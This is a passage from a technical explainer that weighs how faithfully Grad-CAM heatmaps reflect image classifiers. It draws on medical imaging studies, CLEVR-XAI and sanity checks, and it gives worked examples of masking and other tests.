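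The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists could come from either the map or the network, and the researchers acknowledge that their results don't show which. A network might, for example, detect catheters partly from other signs that a patient is in intensive care, and a faithful map would then score lower. Differences between the seven methods come from the methods themselves, because all seven explained the same DenseNet-121.

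*SHAMSUL* (2023) used the same annotations to test Grad-CAM and LRP alongside LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate the importance of image regions by changing them and rerunning the network. All four fell well short of the human outlines and failed on lung lesions. LIME and SHAP do not depend on the last layer's grid, so the grid probably doesn't fully explain the failure on lesions, and the network may have been using other evidence.

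Saliency maps can be compared with where radiologists look, which is a different standard from the regions they outline. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021), combining the maps for all classes with equal weight brought Grad-CAM closer to eye-tracking records. This makes sense because a radiologist searches the whole image for every possible finding, whereas an ordinary Grad-CAM map concerns only one. Closer agreement with gaze does not show which map better explains the network.

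### Pneumothorax and pneumonia: maps against a fixed guess

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) included a baseline that does not use the patient's image. It is the average of all the annotated areas in the training and validation sets, and it serves as the map for every patient. A useful heatmap should at least perform better than this baseline.

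The study tested eight methods on InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121, using 246 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 601 with pneumonia. It scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the heatmap's brightest pixels lie inside the annotated region and few pixels in that region are dim.

| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average annotation, same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
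| XRAI, the best of the eight methods | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the finding | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the fixed average on pneumothorax and scored lower than it on pneumonia. XRAI, which scores whole image regions instead of separate pixels, was the only method to beat the average on both.

This result is a serious problem for anyone who uses Grad-CAM to find disease. It is weaker evidence about whether Grad-CAM shows what the classifier used, since the classifier may have recognised treated patients by their chest drains.

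Three further tests did not use annotations. In one, the randomisation test, the researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. By the end, Grad-CAM's maps differed from the originals at least as much as maps of two unrelated X-rays differed from each other, so they depended on what the network had learned. XRAI failed this test on both datasets, although it led in localisation. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* reports a similar result for Grad-CAM on VGG-19, ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2. But when other researchers applied these tests to X-rays of the upper limb, Grad-CAM failed the randomisation test, so a method that passes on one kind of image may fail on another.

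The remaining two tests compared maps from separately trained networks, first with the same architecture and then with different ones, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. Grad-CAM scored below 0.5 in both comparisons on pneumothorax and above 0.5 in both on pneumonia. Networks trained to locate the finding scored 0.976 and 0.802. Those scores are high partly because two outlines of a small pneumothorax are both mostly black. Two classifiers can also reach the same answer from different evidence, in which case faithful maps should differ.

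Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, made subtle changes to chest X-rays and measured how closely changes in the saliency map followed changes in the prediction. The best correlation among seven methods was 0.25 for sensitivity and 0.12 for robustness. They also lowered a commercial prototype's AUROC by 8.6% without affecting its maps. The network's use of context outside an annotation cannot explain these results, because the test compares the map only with the network's own output. However, the correlations are not specific to Grad-CAM.

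*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports much better localisation, with Grad-CAM reaching an IoU of 0.72 and a pointing-game score of 0.91 on 912 CT images. This IoU equals the radiologists' best average in CheXlocalize, which was for enlarged hearts. Three radiologists judged that the maps missed or barely marked only three to five lesions, typically ones under 3 mm or with low contrast.

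That is hard to reconcile with the X-ray results unless the lesions covered many cells or the grid was unusually fine. The radiologists' accuracy also rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw the heatmaps, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already read every scan once without the heatmaps, and a second reading alone could explain part of both gains.

### Lung findings that seemed to come from the heart

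For three-dimensional CT scans, Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over depth as well as height and width. In a chest scan, each channel therefore has the same weight everywhere in the chest.

Draelos and Carin (2021), in *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes*, examined the effect on RAD-ChestCT, a set of 36,316 scans. Their network, AxialNet, predicts 80 kinds of abnormality. It passes 135 groups of three slices through the same convolutional layers, scores each group with one fully connected layer, and averages the scores:

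$$s_m=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf w_m\cdot\mathbf z_h+b_m.$$

Here $\mathbf z_h$ denotes the final features of slice group $h$, $\mathbf w_m$ the weights for abnormality $m$, and $H$ the number of groups. The gradient for group $h$ is $\mathbf w_m/H$, the same for every $h$. Multiplying it by the features gives exactly the terms the network adds up, so HiResCAM's guarantee extends to this design.

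The formula also shows that Grad-CAM's error here comes entirely from averaging within the slice, where the weights for the lungs and the heart can be quite different. Averaging over slices adds no error because the gradient doesn't vary between them.

In the published examples, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart or the body wall for three lung findings: groundglass (a hazy patch), opacity and aspiration. Given the same network, scan and finding, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* shows further examples from this network. The two methods gave similar maps for great vessel atherosclerosis, interstitial lung disease and honeycombing.

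Draelos and Carin suggest that these lung findings activate channels for light grey tissue, and that the heart is a lighter grey than the lung around it. Averaging the gradient would then make the heart brighter than the lung in the Grad-CAM heat map, even if the network used those channels only in the lung.

These pictures show that the error can happen, not how often it does. The paper also includes a measurement, called OrganIoU, which is the share of the highlighted cells that lie in the organ where the finding belongs:

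| Network | Data | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| BodyConv, an older design | Subset | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| BodyCAM, with a pooled head | Subset | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| AxialNet without pretraining | Subset | 15.1% | 14.1% |
| AxialNet | Subset | 18.7% | 21.5% |
| AxialNet | Full set | 20.1% | 20.7% |
| AxialNet with organ penalty | Full set | 21.4% | 27.6% |

BodyConv shows the widest gap, but its median AUROC was 50.2%, about chance level. The methods differed by only 0.6 points for AxialNet trained in the ordinary way on the full set.

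The gap grew to 6.2 points when the researchers added a training penalty for evidence outside the correct organ. They computed the penalty from HiResCAM maps, so the training directly improved HiResCAM's score. The heart and body-wall examples also come from this version of the network. Grad-CAM's low score is still informative, because the penalty changed where the network's evidence came from and Grad-CAM's maps barely showed the change.

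Even with the penalty, 72.4% of the cells that HiResCAM highlighted were outside the expected organ. HiResCAM's maps are exact at this layer, so most of this mismatch comes from the network or from the organ outlines, which the researchers generated automatically. A cell's receptive field can also extend into a neighbouring organ. In one patient, HiResCAM showed that the network without the penalty predicted atherosclerosis, a disease of the arteries, from fat in the body wall. Body fat is a risk factor, so this was useful context, but relying on it worked less well for a thinner patient with visible disease in the vessel. The network without the penalty scored that patient 108% above average, while the network with the penalty, which relied more on the vessel, scored the same patient 157% above average.

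HiResCAM sometimes highlighted only one of several nodules, or hazy areas in only one lung when both had them. Draelos and Carin attribute this to the classifier, which can label the whole scan correctly after finding a single clear example.

### Slides with thousands of patches

Whole-slide pathology images can contain billions of pixels. Software usually cuts a slide into thousands of patches, turns each into a list of features, and pools the patches into a single prediction. The pooling rule determines which patches receive a gradient.

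If the network averages the patch scores, as AxialNet does, every patch gets the same gradient. If it takes the highest score, only the patch with that score gets a gradient. Averaging that gradient over 10,000 patches gives a small weight, but rescaling the heatmap hides how small it is. Grad-CAM then highlights every patch where the same channels are active, even though the score depends on only one patch.

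Attention pooling lies between these extremes. The network gives each patch $i$ a share of attention $a_i$, and the shares add up to 1. If $\mathbf h_i$ contains the patch's features and $v_i=\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf h_i$ is its own score for the class, the slide's logit is $y=\sum_i a_iv_i$, leaving out any constant. Write $r_i$ for the raw attention score that a softmax turns into $a_i$. The gradient for the patch is

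$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial\mathbf h_i}=a_i\Big(\mathbf w+(v_i-y)\frac{\partial r_i}{\partial\mathbf h_i}\Big).$$

The $\mathbf w$ inside the brackets is the patch's direct effect on the class score, and the rest is its effect through attention. Drawing more attention to a patch raises the class score if the patch scores above the slide's average and lowers it if the patch scores below it. A feature that only attracts attention can therefore have a positive gradient in one patch and a negative one in another.

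If $r_i$ is a linear function of the features, these attention effects add up to exactly zero over the slide. The average gradient is then $\mathbf w/N$ for $N$ patches, and a Grad-CAM map that averages over the whole slide ignores attention altogether. Three patches are enough to see the result:

| Patch | Attention | Own score | Contribution to the logit | Slide-wide Grad-CAM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
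| A | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Grad-CAM shows patch C half as bright as B, though C contributed only a sixth as much. A map of the attention shares would make A the brightest, even though A counted against the class. Real attention modules are often nonlinear, and in those the cancellation is only approximate.

Computing the weights separately for each patch avoids mixing their gradients, but the patches then need a common scale.

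*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review by Innani, You and colleagues (2026), describes gradient signals as correlational and varying with the scanner, the stain and the hospital. Covering part of a slide is also an imperfect check, because a blank square doesn't look like real tissue and can distort the result.

Innani and colleagues also distinguish two properties that heatmap studies often treat as one. An explanation has "causal validity" if changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, and "causability" if it helps a pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding. A map that highlights the edge of a slide has low causability but may still be causally valid.

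### Skin lesions and the smallest sufficient region

*Med-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2026) trains a small network for each image to draw a mask that keeps as few pixels as possible while preserving the classifier's prediction and internal activations. The training also favours smooth, sharply bounded regions and masks that preserve the prediction when random content replaces the background.

Suhail and colleagues compared Med-CAM's masks with Grad-CAM's maps on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, using a ConvNeXt-Small classifier that was 85% accurate. They reported that Grad-CAM's maps broke into separate blobs and spread over healthy skin, fine hairs and lighting artefacts, while Med-CAM's masks followed the lesion's border.

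The evidence is a set of example images from four types of lesion, with no score for either method. It supports the claim that Med-CAM draws sharper shapes, but it cannot show that Grad-CAM misrepresented the classifier, which may have used the surrounding skin or hair. Averaging is unlikely to explain Grad-CAM's less sharp shapes, because ConvNeXt pools its last grid. More likely causes are coarse cells, large receptive fields or what the classifier itself learned to use.

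The classifier's average confidence rose from 75% on the original photographs to 93% on the masked ones. That figure covers only Med-CAM's masks, and the training directly rewards a high probability for the predicted class. If hiding the rest of the picture makes the classifier more certain, the mask probably leaves out evidence against the diagnosis. A minimal mask shows one region that is enough for the prediction, but other regions may have mattered to the original decision.

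### Sounds, signals and files drawn as pictures

A spectrogram is a picture of sound, with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Researchers can feed it to an ordinary image network and compute Grad-CAM as usual, but each cell of the heatmap then covers a span of time and a band of frequencies instead of a patch of a scene.

If ten seconds of sound with frequencies up to 8,000 Hz are drawn as a 224×224-pixel spectrogram with a linear frequency scale, each cell of a 7×7 Grad-CAM map covers 1.4 seconds and about 1,140 Hz. A 50-millisecond click takes up 3.5% of a cell's width. The pitch of most speaking voices, roughly 100 to 300 Hz, falls within the bottom row, so the map cannot separate a low voice from a high one.

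Position also matters more in a spectrogram than in a photograph. A cat is still a cat if it moves up the picture, but a rising tone at 500 Hz may come from a different source than one at 5,000 Hz. A head with separate weights for each position can use a "rising tone" channel at one frequency and ignore it at the other, but Grad-CAM highlights both. If the network pools its last grid instead, any frequency information it uses must already be in the channels, and the map doesn't show it.

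In a spectrogram, a musical note appears as a stack of parallel bands, and the spacing between them determines its pitch. If Grad-CAM highlighted the bands, the heatmap would not show whether the network used their spacing or just one band.

The malware study that compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM turned programs into images, which software can do by laying out a program's bytes in rows. If each row holds 224 bytes, the last byte of one row and the first byte of the next are neighbours in the file but sit at opposite edges of the image. A single 32×32 cell covers 32 separate stretches of the program, each 32 bytes long and starting 224 bytes after the previous one. HiResCAM uses the same grid, so its cells are split across the file in the same way. An analyst would need to convert a bright cell back into those byte ranges before looking for the suspicious code.

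## Testing a map before relying on it

It is impossible to tell from a Grad-CAM map alone whether it leaves out evidence, so the map needs other checks. Counting grid cells can be done by hand, comparing maps takes a few extra backward passes, and masking takes one run of the network per region.

### Seven checks in order

1. Count the cells that the target covers. If there are fewer than about four, the map's peak can miss the target even when every weight is right, so a miss is weak evidence about the network.
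2. Confirm which tensor the software stored. One way is to set that tensor to zero and run two different images through the network. If the two images still get different logits, information is reaching the output by another path, and the map leaves it out.
3. Compare maps at two depths, with a separate weight for each cell at the shallower layer. A region that is bright at both depths does not owe its brightness to the choice of layer. One that is bright only at the shallower layer may be a small target or just noise, and is worth masking later.
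4. Compare the logit map with a map for a contrastive target. A region that is bright only on the logit map supports the rival class about as much as the explained class.
5. Look at the signed map, before the ReLU. Negative cells count against the class. Cells near zero are ambiguous, because they may contain nothing relevant or strong channels that cancel.
6. Mask the highlighted region, then some unhighlighted ones, and record the target score each time. If only the highlighted region lowers the score, this supports the map. If an unhighlighted region lowers it, the map has missed evidence.
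7. Randomise the network's weights and compute the map again. If it barely changes, the original map reveals little about the trained network. If it changes, the map depends on the weights but may still highlight the wrong place.

Masking the highlighted region sometimes leaves the network's score unchanged. The map may be wrong, or the network may have enough evidence elsewhere. Suppose a network gives a score of 2 if it finds either of two marks. Covering one mark leaves the score at 2, but covering both lowers it to 0, so it helps to mask regions together as well as one at a time.

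### A ruler that the map missed

All the numbers in this example are invented. A VGG-16 sorts photographs of moles into benign and malignant. One photograph shows a mole 80 pixels across, with a ruler along the bottom edge to show its size. The network classifies the mole as malignant, and Grad-CAM highlights it.

The mole covers 25 of the 196 cells and the ruler covers 10, so both are large enough, although the ruler is only one cell high. The software stored the right tensor. The logit map, the contrastive map and a map from a 28×28 layer all peak on the mole, though the 28×28 map also has a few faint specks along the ruler. The ruler's cells are close to zero on the signed map. So far there is little reason to doubt the map.

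The user then covers one region at a time with skin copied from elsewhere in the photograph:

| Region covered | Malignant logit | Benign logit | Difference | Probability of malignant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Mole | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Ruler | 1.1 | 1.4 | −0.3 | 43% |
| Plain skin, same area as the ruler | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 87% |

Covering the ruler lowers the difference by 2.3, more than twice as much as covering the mole, and changes the prediction to benign. Covering plain skin barely changes the difference, so the drop is unlikely to come from covering alone. The network relied heavily on the ruler, even though the heatmap left it dark.

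In this example, averaging the gradients hid the ruler. One channel responds to straight lines, and its gradient is 0.93 in each of the ruler's 10 cells and −0.05 in each of the other 186. The gradients sum to $9.3-9.3=0$, so the channel's weight is zero and it disappears from the map. If the channel's value is 0.2 in each of the ruler's cells, multiplying gradient by value in each cell and adding the results gives $10\times0.93\times0.2=1.86$. This is close to the 1.9 drop in the malignant logit, and a HiResCAM map would show this contribution.

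One photograph isn't enough to show that the network relies on rulers in general, so the user could paste the ruler into photographs of benign moles and count how many the network now classifies as malignant.

### Insertion and deletion curves

Insertion and deletion curves extend masking to the whole map. For a deletion curve, software removes image pixels in order from the brightest on the map to the dimmest, reruns the network at each stage and plots the class probability against the share of pixels removed. If the map ranks the evidence well, the probability falls early and the area under the curve is small.

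Suppose the probability is 0.9 at the start and falls to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 as the software removes each quarter of the pixels. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.30. A worse map of the same image might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, with an area of 0.60. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the brightest pixels first, so a larger area is better.

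Neither number means much without a comparison. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, suggest comparing against the results of removing pixels in random order and in the most damaging order a search can find.

These curves need no annotations, so they avoid assuming that the network used the labelled object. As with removal tests, however, the probability may fall because the picture has become strange rather than because the evidence the network used is gone. Rao and colleagues add that a blanked-out patch can still influence the network through its shape and position. For instance, covering the ruler with a grey bar would leave a long straight object at the bottom of the photograph.

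Another test, Remove and Retrain, tries to solve this by removing the highlighted pixels from every training image and training a new network on the results, so that its training data includes the gaps. But the test measures how well the new network performs without those pixels, which may differ from how much the original network used them.

A single removal score is a weak basis for choosing an explanation method, because two removal tests can disagree about the same maps. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compared methods on 565 ImageNet photographs. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 6.15 when the software removed the first 20% of pixels, slightly worse than the 5.91 for a plain pixel gradient. On selectivity, another removal score, Grad-CAM was clearly better, with 4.34 against 5.03. Lower is better on both scores.

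### What weight randomisation tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the simpler requirement that a map explaining a trained network should change when the training is undone. Their main test, which Arun and colleagues later ran on chest X-rays, replaces the trained weights with random ones from the output down, in 17 stages for Inception v3. They also tried randomising one layer at a time and leaving the others intact.

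In a companion test, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set, though they could still only guess on new images. If a map looks the same for one of these networks as for one trained on the correct labels, it can't be showing what connects the images to their labels.

Grad-CAM passed both tests. Its maps changed as the researchers randomised the weights, and became more fragmented when they shuffled the labels. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed when the weights were random, and resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Selvaraju and colleagues showed Guided Grad-CAM maps to crowd workers, so those experiments tested how people used a method that fails the weight randomisation test.

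Whether Grad-CAM passes depends partly on how the researcher compares the maps. On one of the measures for Inception v3, structural similarity, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Smooth maps with large dark areas may get high similarity scores even when their bright regions differ, which would make this measure a poor one for Grad-CAM.

Even a clear pass proves only that the map depends on the weights. In the first two-cell example of averaging, Grad-CAM's map was $[3,3]$ although only the first cell mattered. If random weights of −1 and 0.4 replace the original 2 and 0, their average is −0.3 and the ReLU leaves a blank map. The map has changed completely, so Grad-CAM passes even though its original map was wrong.

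This also happens in real networks. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* notes that Grad-CAM passes these tests, but shows it highlighting places that the network did not use. The ruler example would pass too, because random weights would almost certainly change the map over the mole.

Adebayo and colleagues present their tests as a way to rule methods out for certain tasks, "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Later work casts doubt on even that use. *Playing the Network Backward* treats the backward pass as weighted paths through the network. After randomisation, the paths differed from the originals about as much as the paths of two unrelated random networks differ from each other. Some of the heatmaps still resembled the originals, because the change was lost when the paths were added up into a picture. This helps explain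 why a method fails, but someone who sees only the heatmap still can't tell a trained network from a randomised one. The experiment covered gradients and a form of LRP, not Grad-CAM.

### Overlap with an object as a test of faithfulness

The main objection to overlap scores is that a low score can mean either that the map is wrong or that the network used something other than the object, as in the example of the boat and the water. A high score is no more reliable, as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also point out.

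Arras and colleagues add two objections to the scores. A map gets a higher IoU for covering the whole object, even though the network may need only part of it. And a method that always points to the centre of the image does well in the pointing game, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle.

They reply that overlap becomes informative once the experimenter controls where the evidence is. DiFull and the blind-zone study did this by cutting connections inside the network. The experimenter can also leave the network unchanged and control the images, so that only one object contains the answer. A map that misses that object is then probably wrong.

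### CLEVR-XAI: questions about synthetic scenes

CLEVR-XAI consists of 10,000 computer-generated pictures, each with 3 to 10 cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface. The network receives a picture and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" It correctly answered 98.2% of 39,761 questions that each concern a single object. Each picture comes with several questions, so a good map has to highlight different objects as the question changes.

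The maps were scored in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's brightness that falls on the target object. Rank accuracy is the share of the brightest pixels that fall inside the target, counting only as many pixels as the target contains.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy, large targets | Rank accuracy, large targets | Brightness on any object |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
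| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

Grad-CAM scored lowest of all the methods in the study on the full set of questions. About two thirds of its brightness lay on the empty background. Its median rank accuracy was 0.01, so on half of the questions almost none of its brightest pixels fell on the target. Guided Grad-CAM did much better, but no better than guided backpropagation alone.

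These scores would be unfair if the network used something other than the target. The researchers therefore looked separately at questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself, and Grad-CAM's mass accuracy was again 0.09. For questions about shape, the network could still be using shadows, which the masks leave out.

Some details of the comparison put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage. The other methods produce three values per pixel, one for each colour, and the researchers chose the best of ten ways to combine them. For mass accuracy, the best choices squared the values, which concentrates brightness in the strongest pixels. Grad-CAM's map has one value per position, so it didn't get this advantage. But squaring doesn't change the order of the pixels, and Grad-CAM was also last on rank accuracy. The researchers also left out images where Grad-CAM's map was completely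 blank, which helped its results.

Grad-CAM did poorly whether it used the output of the last convolution, of its ReLU or of the normalisation layer that follows, so the choice of tensor explains little. The size of the target mattered much more. On objects of more than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55, slightly above input-times-gradient.

Arras and colleagues attribute the gap to the averaging of gradients, which is plausible because this network's head compares pairs of cells and can treat each position differently. But they applied the other methods to the pixels and Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM's coarse grid must account for some of the gap. The study did not include a HiResCAM map from the same layer, which would have separated the two causes.

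The ranking almost reverses the result of the randomisation tests, where Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. Arras and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust randomisation tests, since they examine a damaged network instead of the one that made the prediction. But the results may be compatible, because guided backpropagation can highlight the right object in a working network and still produce much the same picture when the weights are randomised. It would then help locate the evidence for a prediction but wouldn't reveal that a network was broken.

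### Looking for a cue that nobody has named

In CLEVR-XAI, the researchers know which object matters, but someone checking a real network may be looking for a misleading cue without knowing what it is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) recreated this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted three cues (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Each cue appeared with only one class.

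To confirm that a network had learned the cue, the researchers added it to images the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if it reclassified more than 85% of these images into the cue's class. Normal networks, trained for comparison, reclassified fewer than 10%.

The study tested four pixel-level methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. It did not test Grad-CAM. When the tag was in the picture and the network relied on it, the maps highlighted it. On hand X-rays, the maps' structural similarity to a correct map was between 0.65 and 0.81.

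But the maps also highlighted the tag when the network did not use it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. A bright tag was therefore weak evidence that the network used it. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, and maps of images without the cue did not clearly show that the network relied on it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Without a warning about possible cues, participants did not conclusively reject the faulty networks, whichever explanation they saw. With a warning, only the group that used a method that tests for a named concept, such as stripes, rejected them. That group's median rating was 2, compared with 3 for people who saw SmoothGrad maps.

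*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how far this applies, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing kinds of explanation on the task. For Grad-CAM, the closest evidence is Birchfield's white square, which the map highlighted every time. The square was a visible cue in a known place, comparable to the easiest condition here. A blurred background would probably be harder, because Grad-CAM could highlight the background without showing that blur was the reason.

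### Comparing maps at equal granularity

Localisation scores can also depend on how finely a method divides the image. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, splits a photograph into about 80 irregular patches and gives every pixel in a patch the same value, so its highest value covers a whole patch, typically about 1,000 pixels. The common software rule for the pointing game counts a hit if any of those pixels lies on the object, while a method with a single brightest pixel scores a hit only if that pixel lies on the object.

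*Playing the Network Backward* rescored the maps in two ways. One picks a single pixel at random from those that share the maximum. The other first averages every map over blocks of 16×16 pixels, so that all methods have the same granularity. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Method | Usual rule | One random maximum pixel | Equal 16×16 blocks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| KernelSHAP | 96.5% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
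| LIME | 92.6% | 72.9% | 84.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 87.3% | 86.2% | 95.9% |
| LRP | 84.2% | 84.2% | 95.8% |

KernelSHAP scored 9.2 points higher than Grad-CAM under the usual rule but 4.7 points lower with equal blocks. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM also moved ahead of both patch-based methods, and LRP rose from 69.2% to 90.8%. Averaging over blocks also helps pixel-level methods by smoothing away isolated bright pixels. The equal-block scores are a fairer comparison of which part of the image each method highlights, but they hide differences in fine detail. They still measure localisation, so they don't establish that Grad-CAM is the more faithful method.

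### Failures that no heatmap test detects

A map can highlight the right place without showing which feature there is important, as with the earlier patch of striped orange fur. Masking the fur doesn't help, because it removes both the stripes and the colour. Changing one feature at a time would separate their effects, but the user has to think of the right feature first.

A cue that covers the whole image is even harder to detect. Adebayo and colleagues mention an Inception-v3 network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner used to take the X-ray. If a scanner leaves a faint texture everywhere, no region stands out, and masking one region leaves the same texture in all the others. The practical test is to compare the network's error rates on images from different scanners, without using a heatmap.
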